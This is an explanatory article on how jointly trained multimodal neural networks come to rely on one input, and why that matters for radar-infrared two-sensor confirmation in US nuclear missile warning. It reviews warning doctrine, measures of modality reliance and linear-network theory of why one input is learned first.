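# Reliance on one input in jointly trained multimodal models, and what it means for radar-infrared missile warning

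## Two-sensor missile warning and networks trained on two inputs

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as sound and images, or radar returns and infrared data. Engineers usually train all its parts together, and the trained network often relies mainly on one modality and makes little use of the other. In a program that sorts video clips, this results in some lost accuracy. The problem is more serious in missile warning, because the United States watches for nuclear attack with two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars, so that one can check the other.

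Suppose a model receives infrared data from a satellite and data from a radar, and reports an attack. The officer on duty knows that both sensors feed the model and concludes that both have confirmed the attack. Both sensors confirm an attack only if the data from each separately supports the warning, so that contrary data from either could have prevented it. If the model had learned to rely only on the infrared data, it would give the same report whatever the radar data contained, and the officer would mistake one sensor's evidence for two. There is no known public test of a warning model for this fault, so any assessment of the risk has to rely on theory, experiments with other networks, and the history of the warning systems themselves.

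### What the two sensors detect, and when

Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor's exhaust plume. The Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, a 1970s-era American system, tracked missiles by the plume's infrared radiation, according to the AU Space Primer (2003), an Air Force teaching text. The bright plume appears early in flight but disappears when the motor burns out and the missile begins to coast. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the official directive on the duties of US missile-warning units, therefore assigns satellite crews to detect ballistic missiles in powered flight. The Heritage Foundation repeats a report that China's infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds.

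A radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance and direction, whether the object is hot or cold. Successive echoes give a track, from which a computer can predict where the missile will land. A ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises over the horizon, a limit the earliest warning radars also had, as The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) recounts. For a missile fired from another continent, the radar track begins minutes after the satellites have detected the plume.

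Those minutes come out of a short schedule. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, American planners allow 30 minutes from reliable warning to the launch of land-based missiles, and the launch sequence takes at least five of them. That leaves at most 25 minutes for satellite and radar detection, the operators' assessment, the call to the president and the decision. There is time to wait for the radar, but waiting leaves less time for the other steps.

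### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology is the practice of checking a possible missile attack with two sensors that work by different physical principles. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, covered it in a September 2011 instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16. The government released a redacted version of the 111-page instruction in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request from the Nautilus Institute. Peter Hayes, the institute's director, goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). He warns that Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since, though he thinks the main design still holds. Some of the hardware is no longer in use, because the Space Force has retired the last two DSP missile-warning satellites, as Albon reported in October in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era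 Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

Missile warning uses sensors based on different physics because they make different mistakes. Under the instruction's definition of detection, crews distinguish a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and satellites already in orbit. Glare can look like a plume to an infrared detector, but it returns no radar echo. Radar also picks up satellites, which have no plume. If the sensors' errors are independent, the probability that both err at once is the product of their individual probabilities. In an invented example where each sensor raises a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, both would do so in the same hour about once in a million hours.

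That gain depends entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. A fault in a computer that handles both streams could break that independence by putting the same phantom missile on both displays. If a model in effect uses infrared alone, the false-alarm rate in this example is one in a thousand, but the officer reading its output believes it is one in a million.

Requiring both sensors to detect an attack also means missing a real one whenever either sensor misses it. For short-range missiles in regional wars, Strategic Command instead adopted a policy of "assured" warning, under which crews send the fastest report they can and tolerate more false ones. Strategic warning, which concerns nuclear attack on the United States and its allies, has to be "unambiguous". The instruction repeats that word so often that Hayes objects to it. He argues that real information in a crisis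 is normally degraded, and that assuming it will be unambiguous is probably "misleading if not delusional".

Where the instruction uses the term "dual phenomenology", it is describing coverage. Strategic Command rated the infrared system and the radar system separately by how much of a threat area each could cover: red for less than 25 percent, yellow for 25 to 74.9 percent, and green for 75 percent or more. It then used the two ratings to assess "warning coverage", the extent to which the whole system could detect land-based and submarine-launched missiles with both infrared and radar. If the satellites were green and the radars red over some stretch of ocean, commanders would know in advance that radar might not be able to check a launch there.

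When crews detect an event, they use features such as its location and heading to judge whether it threatens US interests, a step called discrimination, and then notify the command centers. The instruction allowed a sensor's operators to send a notification based on that sensor's data alone. Warning staff then correlate the event across sources, and the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, assesses whether North America is under attack. Hayes writes that Strategic Command uses dual phenomenology to determine the threat level of an event first seen from space. He reproduces figures from a 1985 thesis showing that conferences to evaluate possible threats had increased fourfold since the late 1970s, and that only six events led to the more serious threat assessment conference.

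Two other procedures in the instruction could be mistaken for two-sensor confirmation. "Two action release", part of the regional warning system, requires one operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a message goes out. It guards against accidental release, and the site commander could reduce it to a single action in a crisis. "Stereo coverage" means that two infrared satellites view the same area from different angles, which helps locate a missile in three dimensions, but both satellites still depend on the same plume.

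### A reporting standard or a condition on launch

Writers on the subject often confuse whether the United States wants two sensors to agree before it reports an attack with whether it requires them to agree before it launches.

Space Operations Command requires its units to supply unambiguous warning, and its directive states that the outputs of the infrared satellites "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". A strategic warning based on infrared alone therefore does not meet the command's standard. The same passage describes the satellites and the ground radars as separate and distinct systems that help confirm an attack for national leaders.

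Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) make a slightly stronger claim in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They write that in the American system an alert follows only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. They presumably mean an alert at one of the later stages, since SI 534-16 let a single sensor's crew notify the command centers. Richter and Tom (2026) explicitly claim such a requirement for launch in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. They write that two different information sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States retaliates, but they cite no official text for this.

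Official doctrine clearly requires an order from the president, the only person with authority to approve nuclear use (Atlantic Council, 2024). Planners have also kept the option of launching on warning. A directive from President Reagan, published by the National Security Archive (2019), included that option in its criteria for nuclear war planning. None of these texts requires a president to wait for radar confirmation. A classified rule may do so, but on the public evidence two-sensor confirmation is a reporting standard, and the claim that it is also a condition for launch comes from analysts.

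This makes the form of the report more important. If the safeguard works through what officers tell the president, a model that scores or summarizes the sensor data for those officers is part of the safeguard.

### How a network with two inputs learns

The simplest relevant design has two encoders. An encoder is the part of a network that turns one modality into features, which are lists of numbers that summarize the input. One encoder computes features z₁ from the infrared data x₁, and the other computes features z₂ from the radar data x₂. A fusion layer, the first layer to receive information from both modalities, combines z₁ and z₂. The remaining layers turn the result into an output p, the model's estimate of the probability of an attack.

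Training needs a measure of error, or loss. A common one charges −log p for each example that was an attack and −log(1 − p) for each one that was not, and averages over all the examples. For a real attack, an output of 0.99 costs about 0.01 and an output of 0.5 costs about 0.69. Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. For every adjustable weight w in the network, the computer works out how the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a little in the direction that lowers it:

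w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Joint training uses the same L to update the weights of both encoders and of everything after the fusion layer.

The loss depends only on p and the right answer, not on which inputs produced p. If the infrared data alone are enough to tell attacks from non-attacks in a set of training examples, a network that uses only z₁ can reach the same loss on that set as a network that weighs z₁ and z₂ together. Nothing in the loss favors the network that uses both. The two networks would differ only when the sensors disagree, which is the case dual phenomenology is meant to handle.

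Designers can combine the modalities at different stages. In early fusion, they join the raw or lightly processed inputs and feed them to a single network. In intermediate fusion, they join the features computed by separate encoders, as in the design above. In late fusion, a separate network for each modality produces a score, and a rule or a small additional layer combines the scores. Late fusion is attractive for warning because an officer can compare the infrared and radar scores, provided the display shows them. However, a trained combining layer can still give one of the scores almost no weight.

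### The public record on AI in missile warning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American warning systems as semi-automated. Software helps detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. No known official source describes a jointly trained radar-infrared network in the nuclear warning chain.

Official statements about AI in this area are mostly general. *Space Command using experimentation to field high-need capabilities* (Albon, 2025) reported that General Stephen Whiting said in April 2025 that US Space Command had produced its first strategy for AI and machine learning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, was more specific in written testimony to the Senate in March 2025. According to Saltini and colleagues' summary, he called AI central to modernizing nuclear command and control, for processing data and supporting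 decisions, and said that human judgment would remain the final authority on nuclear use. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command and control of Golden Dome, but Golden Dome is a missile-defense program with a different tolerance for false alarms.

The closest public document to a specification is a solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, which Peck (2026) quotes in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The project, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", is meant to fuse radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The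 alerts may go to analysts or drive automated workflows. None of the requirements Peck quotes calls for a separate score from each sensor. Proposals were due on September 24, 2026. The solicitation is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants to buy. It covers space and missile threats in general, and the quoted text doesn't mention the nuclear warning chain.

Learned fusion is further along in defense research. *Fusion-Based Target Recognition Systems*, a 2023 fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes machine-learning systems that combine infrared, optical and radar imaging to identify mobile targets and theater ballistic missiles. The laboratory uses both decision-level fusion, which corresponds to late fusion, and feature-level fusion, which corresponds to intermediate fusion. In one experiment on synthetic data, fusing results from a visible and near-infrared band with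 results from a mid-wave infrared band worked better than using either band alone in several lighting conditions. The mid-wave band compensated for the visible and near-infrared band at night, and the reverse happened in the early morning, when targets blended into a background of similar temperature. In another experiment, classifiers performed poorly in certain lighting conditions that were missing from their training data. This result probably matters more for warning, because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack and a warning model would have to learn from test launches and simulations.

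Decisive Analytics Corporation, a small company, has a project closer to the sensors in question. An undated abstract on the aggregator site Inknowvation describes the second phase of its work under a federal small-business research program, a single algorithm that fuses data from several infrared satellites, and from radars "when available", to follow high-speed maneuvering weapons. The algorithm tracks and identifies objects jointly, so that each task informs the other. The abstract mentions sensor signature models within a common mathematical framework, which need not mean a neural network. It is no substitute for an official award notice, but it does show that the engineers expect to run the algorithm without radar data some of the time.

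The laboratory claims in its fact sheet that fusion reduces false alarms from decoys in target recognition, but it gives no rates. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude, but Agahi describes only what it could do "if successful". Saltini and colleagues write that, from official hints and the work of research centers, "we can assume" that warning systems will use AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. Their guess is reasonable, because averaging over sensors suppresses noise that affects only one of them. But they offer no measurements, and a lower average rate of false alarms would not show that the remaining ones had passed two independent checks.

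Richter and Tom take up that second problem in their study of China, which has built both infrared satellites and large warning radars. They cite several papers by researchers with ties to the Chinese military who combine a missile's characteristics from many sensors into one fused output, in some cases with AI-assisted models. They acknowledge that this does not prove China lacks a two-sensor rule. But they worry that a fused verdict makes it harder to trace a detection to its sensor, and that operators with minutes to act may trust a high-confidence verdict in place of agreement between two separate systems. One sign that would reassure them is a separate assessment for each type of sensor, which would let an officer see when the satellites and radars disagree. With only the fused verdict, someone would have to test how much the model's output depends on each input.

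## How reliance on one input is defined and measured

Modality dominance means that a network's output depends mostly on one modality, whether or not that is justified. A radar-infrared network shows it if a test finds that the output stays almost the same whatever radar data the network receives. The network also shows modality neglect if it uses the radar data less than the information in that data warrants.

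This result has at least three possible explanations. The infrared estimate may be so much more accurate that low weight on the radar is justified. The radar encoder may never have learned to extract anything useful from its data. Or the encoder may produce good features that the later layers don't use. The output alone can't distinguish these cases, but their remedies differ. In the first case there may be nothing to repair, while in the third engineers could retrain only the later layers.

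### When one sensor deserves most of the weight

Take two sensors, A and B, that both estimate the same quantity, such as a missile's position along a line. Their errors are independent, average out to zero and have typical sizes (standard deviations) σ_A and σ_B. A weighted average of the two estimates, with weights w_A and 1 − w_A, has variance

w_A² σ_A² + (1 − w_A)² σ_B²

Setting the derivative with respect to w_A to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

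w_A = σ_B² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

This is called inverse-variance weighting because each sensor's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. With error sizes of 1 and 3, the weights are 9/10 and 1/10, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.95, slightly better than sensor A alone. Equal weights would give a typical error of 1.58, which is worse than sensor A alone, so one sensor's dominance doesn't by itself show that a model is faulty.

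People seem to weight their senses in much the same way. In a 2002 experiment by Ernst and Banks, adults judged the height of a ridge by looking at it and feeling it. They relied mostly on sight when the image was clear, and more on touch as the experimenters added visual noise. *Temporal representation impairment in developmental dyslexia for unisensory and multisensory stimuli* calls this one of the earliest studies of how people combine redundant information from several senses, and gives the same formula for sight and hearing.

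The best weights can also change from case to case. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that colour cameras usually provide more information than infrared cameras by day, and that infrared often does better at night. The paper measures a network's dependence on each modality by dropping that modality and adding up the absolute changes in the output scores, then compares the two totals. To try to correct a bias from training, its method shifts weight away from the modality with the higher dependence. But the measure can't separate that bias from deserved reliance, so the correction could also take weight away from a sensor that the network relies on because it is accurate.

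Training results also suggest that balance helps only up to a point. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) compared methods for reducing imbalance and adjusted their settings to get different combinations of imbalance and accuracy. Reducing high imbalance steadily improved performance, but once imbalance was fairly low, reducing it more did not improve performance further.

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that both sensors give noisy readings of the same thing. If the infrared sensor detects a bright plume and the radar detects nothing, one of them has probably failed or is responding to something else, and averaging their readings makes little sense. Weighting infrared at 0.9 and radar at 0.1 may locate a missile most accurately and still leave the radar unable to prevent a false warning.

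### Withholding one modality

The most direct way to measure a model's reliance on a modality is to remove it and measure the drop in accuracy. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) defined this measure in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* as the conditional utilization rate, the share of accuracy lost when one modality is withheld and the other is kept.

The networks have two branches, one for each modality. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the model outputs the average of the two. Fusion modules connect the branches at several layers. Each module condenses the features of both branches into two short vectors, h₀ and h₁, and uses them to compute factors that strengthen or weaken the features in each branch. Information from modality m₁ can therefore affect the prediction of the branch that reads m₀.

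To measure how much it does, Wu and colleagues first record the test accuracy of the m₀ branch in normal operation, A(f₀). They then replace h₁ in every fusion module with its average over the training set. The m₀ branch still receives its own input in full, but nothing about the current example reaches it from m₁. The accuracy of this altered branch is A(f₀′), and the conditional utilization rate of m₁ given m₀ is

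u(m₁|m₀) = (A(f₀) − A(f₀′)) / A(f₀)

Doing the same to the other branch gives u(m₀|m₁). The average replaces the condensed features inside the network, not the raw input, so the model never processes an averaged video.

One of their models recognized 25 hand gestures from colour video and depth video, which records the distance to each point. The rate was 0.63 for depth given colour, meaning that the colour branch lost 63 percent of its accuracy without depth, and 0.01 for colour given depth, meaning that the depth branch lost 1 percent without colour. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model relied solely on depth and ignored colour almost completely.

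This is strong evidence of dominance, but "solely" may overstate it. Networks of this kind reached about 80 percent accuracy on the gesture data. If the colour branch started near that level, it would still have got about 30 percent right without depth, against 4 percent from guessing among 25 gestures, so the colour encoder had probably learned something. The rate also describes each branch's prediction, not directly the average of the two that the model reports.

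The rate also doesn't show why one input dominates. A value of 0.01 for colour given depth could mean that depth is the better source, that the colour encoder learned little, or that the depth branch ignored good colour features.

### Shuffling one modality

A permutation test replaces a modality with real data from the wrong example. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffle one modality among the test examples, leave the others in place, and average the accuracy over several shuffles. Their score for modality M is

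P(M) = (accuracy with matched inputs − accuracy with M shuffled) / Z

Z puts different models or tasks on a common scale. To compare models on one task, Z can be each model's own accuracy. To compare tasks, Z can be the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

LXMERT, a network that answers questions about pictures, got 69.0 percent right on one standard test. Its accuracy fell to 36.5 percent with the pictures shuffled and 27.4 percent with the questions shuffled, so it used both. CSS, a model trained partly on altered copies of the examples, was almost as accurate on another test's yes/no questions with the wrong pictures (82.5 percent) as with the correct ones (83.1 percent). Gat and colleagues traced this to a pattern in the answers. For example, "yes" was correct for most test questions that began with "has", and CSS answered "yes" to them.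 This is a convincing case of neglect because the task was to answer from the picture.

A third result from Gat and colleagues looks more like justified weighting. A model that counts people in a crowd from an image and a sound recording had an audio score of 9 percent with high-quality images and 24 percent with low-quality ones. Inverse-variance weighting would predict this greater reliance on sound when the images are worse. But the two scores come from separate image-quality settings, so they don't show that a single network would adjust its weighting from one scene to the next.

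A low permutation score shows that accuracy doesn't depend much on a modality, but not whether the modality contained useful information. Gat and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the label depends on the product of two numbers, one in each modality. With no other useful input, a neural network classified every example correctly, and its accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points when either modality was shuffled. A linear model, which can't represent a product, performed at chance, and shuffling barely changed its accuracy even though the data contained the same information.

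Researchers usually test how informative a modality is by training a unimodal network, which receives only that modality. This would have failed here because neither number alone gives any information about the label. Gat and colleagues list "a false sense of security" among the risks of their score.

### Removing the interaction between modalities

A model may also use two inputs without really combining them. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its output is a sum of two parts, one computed from the text alone and the other from the image alone:

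f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

In an additive model, a given image contributes the same amount to the output whatever text accompanies it. Hessel and Lee's empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP) finds the additive model closest to a trained network. It runs the network on all N² pairings of the N texts and N images in a test set. For each original pair, it adds the average output for the text over all images to the average output for the image over all texts, then subtracts the average over all pairs. If accuracy falls when these values replace the network's outputs, the interaction between the modalities was contributing to the network's accuracy.

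The procedure gives the expected result on tasks designed to need both inputs. On artificial data that required multiplying the inputs, a neural network's score fell from 99.0 to 53.8 percent, close to guessing. LXMERT's score fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on a picture-question test built so that neither input would be enough alone. But on six of seven tasks that used ordinary social-media posts, the best interactive models lost essentially nothing.

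EMAP is of limited use for finding modality neglect. A network that ignores radar completely is additive, with a radar part of zero. A network that gives infrared and radar the proper weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is also additive, so neither would lose accuracy under EMAP. A fall in accuracy rules out a model that uses only one input, but no change is compatible with all three explanations for dominance.

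It also can't distinguish "attack if either sensor reports one" from "attack only if both do", which is the distinction that matters most for confirmation. Hessel and Lee note that an additive model can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two yes/no inputs, all except the one that is true when the inputs differ and the one that is true when they match. Both attack rules are among the 14, because an additive model can give one point for each sensor that reports an attack and set the threshold at one point for "either" or two for "both".

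### Examining the encoders

The tests so far use only the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish an encoder that never learned from one whose features go unused. Researchers commonly tell them apart by examining the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from one encoder's features while the encoder stays fixed. If the probe does well, the features contain useful information in an accessible form, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

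In *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026) attach a probe to every encoder during training and block the probes from changing the encoders. At regular intervals they train the probes on half of a batch and test them on the other half, then smooth the accuracies over time. They call the difference between the highest and lowest smoothed accuracy the utilization gap, and use it to decide which encoder needs a stronger training signal.

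The name is a little misleading because the gap measures the quality of the features, not their use. Vo and colleagues note that probe accuracy is independent of the weight the final classifier gives each modality. Two excellent encoders would have a gap near zero even if the final classifier gave one of them no weight. A large gap could mean that one encoder failed to learn or that one sensor provides less information.

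Comparison with a unimodal network helps to tell these apart. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) gives an extreme example from an artificial image-recognition dataset with three modalities. In one version, the third modality had access to nearly all the data. A network trained on this modality alone, the strongest of the three, reached 74.4 percent accuracy, but the encoder for the same modality inside a jointly trained late-fusion network scored 2.6 percent. The proposed explanation is that the joint network reached zero training error before any of its encoders learned features that distinguish the classes.

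*Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (Khan, Islam and Iqbal, 2026) combines three of these checks into one diagnosis of a network that classifies heart recordings as normal or abnormal. One branch of the network takes the raw waveform and the other takes a spectrogram, an image of how the sound's frequencies change over time. The paper scores the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal recording above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

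They first set the spectrogram input to zero, which changed the AUC by less than 0.001, although that branch held 72 percent of the network's parameters. They then trained one linear probe on the branch's features and another on those of an untrained copy with the same starting weights. The copy is needed because even random features preserve some information about the input, so a probe can beat chance on an encoder that has learned nothing. The probe on the trained branch did hardly better than the one on the copy. Finally, they trained the same spectrogram branch alone, and it reached 0.93 on held-out recordings. The spectrogram therefore contained useful information that the branch could learn but had not learned in joint training.

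If the probe had done much better than the untrained copy, the same deletion result would have suggested that the final layers underused good features. Khan and colleagues would have withheld the diagnosis if the branch had also failed when trained alone. They withheld it on two other sets of recordings, though on one of them the deletion and probe tests alone would have indicated a collapse. The exact limits deserve some caution because the researchers added one after the experiments and based another partly on earlier results, but the main finding doesn't depend on the exact values.

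The network was not trained on all-zero spectrograms, so setting an input to zero might affect its output simply because the input is unfamiliar. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried replacing a branch's features with their training average, and with features shuffled from other recordings. The spectrogram branch stayed near chance when the waveform was removed in any of these three ways.

Even together, the three checks can't show that a low weight is wrong. The fused network scored 0.9412 on held-out recordings and the waveform branch trained alone scored 0.9409, so learning from the spectrogram might have added little. Giving the spectrogram a low weight would then be reasonable in a heart-sound classifier, but a low weight on the second input would not be reasonable in a system where that input is supposed to check the first.

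### When either input is enough

Tests that remove one modality at a time can also miss inputs that the model uses. For example, a warning model might report an attack if either infrared or radar shows evidence of one. In half of the test cases, both sensors detect an attack. In the other half, there is no attack and neither sensor detects anything. These cases are all concordant, meaning that both sensors support the same answer. The model gets every case right with both inputs, and still does if either one is removed, because the other is enough. Each input therefore appears unused, although the model responds to both.

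The table compares this model with one that requires evidence from both sensors and one that uses infrared alone. Removing an input here means setting it to "no evidence".

| | Either sensor is enough | Both sensors are required | Infrared only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy without infrared | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy without radar | 100% | 50% | 100% |
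| Accuracy without either | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Infrared shows an attack, radar is quiet | Attack | No attack | Attack |
| Radar shows an attack, infrared is quiet | Attack | No attack | No attack |

Removing both inputs lowers the "either" model's accuracy to 50 percent, which shows that the model was using at least one of them. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) includes this case in its measures. It scores each modality by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the gain from adding that modality over the different orders in which the modalities can be added. In the "either" model, infrared adds 50 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes after radar, so its value is 25 points, and radar's is the same. But each sensor also gets 25 points in the "both" model, because the first input added gains nothing and the second gains 50 points.

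A further measure from Hu and colleagues, the cooperation score, does separate the two. If V is accuracy, it is

C = V(both) − V(infrared only) − V(radar only) + V(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for the "either" model, where the inputs can substitute for each other, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 for the "both" model, where each input helps only when the other is present. The infrared-only model scores zero.

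Testing every combination can also show that an input that adds almost nothing alongside the others lowers accuracy on its own. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested ten models with text, video and audio corrupted singly and together. Audio added almost nothing when the other inputs were clean, but its Shapley value was negative in seven of the ten models, mainly because accuracy was lower with clean audio alone than with all three inputs corrupted.

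The most informative cases for a warning model are discordant ones, in which the sensors point to different answers. The last two rows of the table distinguish all three models without any calculation. They also show that a model can use both inputs without requiring one sensor to confirm the other. The "either" model uses infrared and radar equally, but neither sensor can prevent a warning that the other triggers.

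Shuffling incidentally creates discordant cases, because it pairs some attacks in one modality with quiet data in the other. In the example above, shuffling radar at random would lower the accuracy of both the "either" and the "both" model to 75 percent on average. Accuracy alone would therefore not distinguish the two models, even though the "either" model's errors would all be false alarms and the "both" model's errors would all be missed attacks.

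Hu and colleagues refine the test by measuring swaps between examples with the same right answer separately from swaps between examples with different right answers, because the two can have opposite effects that cancel in the average. A test for missile warning would also have to count errors separately for attacks and quiet periods. If one test case in a thousand were an attack, a model that missed every attack after the radar data were shuffled would lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy from those misses.

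## Mathematical theory of why one input is learned first

An encoder learns from the errors that the whole network still makes. Once a network predicts well from infrared data, few errors remain, and gradient descent makes only small changes to the radar encoder. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) makes this argument for networks that combine text and images. In its model, the output is a weighted sum of text features and image features, and the gradient for the image encoder is proportional to the remaining error. Text has the clearer signal, and learning from it removes most of the error early in training, so the image encoder stops improving even if its features are still poor.

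This explanation is incomplete, because if the images contain information that the text lacks, some error remains and the image encoder should keep learning from it. The explanation also doesn't predict how long that would take. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) calculated the delay for networks simple enough to analyze by hand.

### Why late fusion creates a delay

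A deep linear network has several layers, each of which only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the whole network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Its training is more complicated because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. In this respect, it resembles the training of realistic networks.

The smallest useful example has two layers and one number per modality, x_A and x_B. With late fusion, the network's estimate of a target y is

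ŷ = a₂a₁x_A + b₂b₁x_B

The loss is the average squared error. Gradient descent changes b₁ in proportion to b₂e_B, and b₂ in proportion to b₁e_B, where e_B is the average of the remaining error, y − ŷ, multiplied by x_B. If b₁ and b₂ are both zero, neither changes, however useful x_B is.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ have the best values for predicting y from x_A alone, while b₁ and b₂ are zero. Every gradient is then zero, although the network could still reduce its loss by using x_B. This is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Late fusion has one set of saddle points where the network uses only A and another where it uses only B. Training starts from small random weights, so b₁ and b₂ are close to zero but not exactly zero. The network moves near a saddle point, stays there while the weights for the unused modality slowly grow, and then leaves. The unimodal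 phase is the period when the network has learned from one modality but not yet from the other.

With early fusion, both inputs pass through the same second-layer weight:

ŷ = w(c_A x_A + c_B x_B)

Gradient descent changes c_B in proportion to we_B. As the network learns from x_A, w grows, and c_B then starts to change quickly too if x_B can reduce the error. Training therefore does not settle at a network that uses only A. When Zhang and colleagues trained both designs on the same data, the early-fusion network learned the two inputs at almost the same time, while the late-fusion network learned them in two separate steps.

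### The length of the delay

Let A be the modality that the network learns first, and let t_A and t_B be the times at which the total weight on each modality reaches half the level at which it settles. For small initial weights, the ratio in a two-layer late-fusion network is approximately

t_B / t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yxA‖ − ‖Σ_yxB‖) / ‖Σ_yxB − Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

All variables have an average of zero, and the symbols have these meanings:

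- Σ_yxA is the list of covariances (average products) between the target y and each component of x_A, and Σ_yxB is the same for x_B.
- Σ_A is the matrix of covariances among the components of x_A, and Σ_A⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Σ_AB is the matrix of covariances between the components of x_A and those of x_B.
- ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The formula follows from exponential growth. While all the weights are small, the weights in each branch grow at a rate proportional to the covariance between that modality and the target. From an initial size u₀, branch A needs about

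t_A = (τ / ‖Σ_yxA‖) ln(1/u₀)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. By then branch B has covered only a fraction ‖Σ_yxB‖ / ‖Σ_yxA‖ of the same logarithmic distance. It covers the rest at a different rate, because the network's error has changed. The product Σ_yxA Σ_A⁻¹ gives the best weights for predicting y from x_A alone, so the denominator of the ratio is the covariance between x_B and the error left after that prediction. Dividing t_B by t_A cancels τ and u₀.

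A simple case has one number per modality and the target y = x_A + x_B, so both inputs matter equally per unit. If σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations, with σ_A the larger, and ρ is a correlation of zero or more, then

Σ_yxA = σ_A² + ρσ_Aσ_B and Σ_yxB = σ_B² + ρσ_Aσ_B

The numerator is σ_A² − σ_B². The denominator simplifies to σ_B²(1 − ρ²), which gives

t_B / t_A = 1 + (σ_A²/σ_B² − 1) / (1 − ρ²)

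The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in x_B that x_A can't predict. The table gives the results when σ_A is twice σ_B.

| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x_B that x_A can't predict | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| t_B / t_A | 4 | 5 | 16.8 | about 152 |

At a correlation of 0.99, a network that took an hour to learn from A would need more than six days to learn from B.

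At a correlation of 1, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with x_A exactly twice x_B. The target is then 1.5x_A, and once the network has learned that weight, it has no errors left to learn from. The network therefore never learns x_B, which would matter only in discordant cases.

Correlation lengthens the delay but doesn't cause it without some inequality between the inputs. With equal variances, the numerator is zero and the ratio is 1 for any ρ below 1, so the network learns even two nearly identical inputs at the same time. Unequal initial weights could also give one input a lead, but the formula assumes that both branches start at the same size.

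The ratio is the same for the logistic loss used to train yes/no classifiers. While the outputs are close to zero, the gradients of this loss are proportional to those of squared error, and this early period of training largely determines the ratio.

### Misattribution and the faster input

During the unimodal phase, the weight on x_A is also wrong if the inputs are correlated. In the example above, it settles temporarily at 1 + ρσ_B/σ_A instead of the correct value of 1. With σ_A twice σ_B and a correlation of 0.5, the weight is 1.25. The network uses x_A partly as a substitute for x_B, which Zhang and colleagues call misattribution. The error disappears once the network learns from x_B. If training ends before then, the network's output will change too much whenever x_A changes and x_B doesn't.

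The network does not necessarily learn the more useful input first. In one simulation, the target was x_A + 4x_B, and the inputs were uncorrelated, with variances of 9 for A and 1 for B. The covariances with the target were 9 for A and 4 for B, so the network learned A first. But A accounts for only 9 of the 25 units of variance in the target, so 64 percent of the loss remained after the network learned it. Learning B first would have left 36 percent.

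This preference depends partly on units. Multiplying x_B by 2.5 before training adds no information, but it raises its covariance with the target from 4 to 10 and would reverse the learning order. Scaling both inputs to the same variance would also put B first here. Engineers often rescale inputs, so this mismatch may be less common in practice than in the theory. With many correlated components per modality, though, matching the overall variances doesn't guarantee that the network learns the more useful modality first.

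### How a temporary bias becomes permanent

Except under perfect redundancy, the linear theory predicts only a delay in learning the second input. Too little training data can make the bias toward the first input permanent. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 numbers per modality and random noise in the target. With 700 training examples, both the early-fusion and late-fusion networks finished with lower error on new data than a unimodal network could reach.

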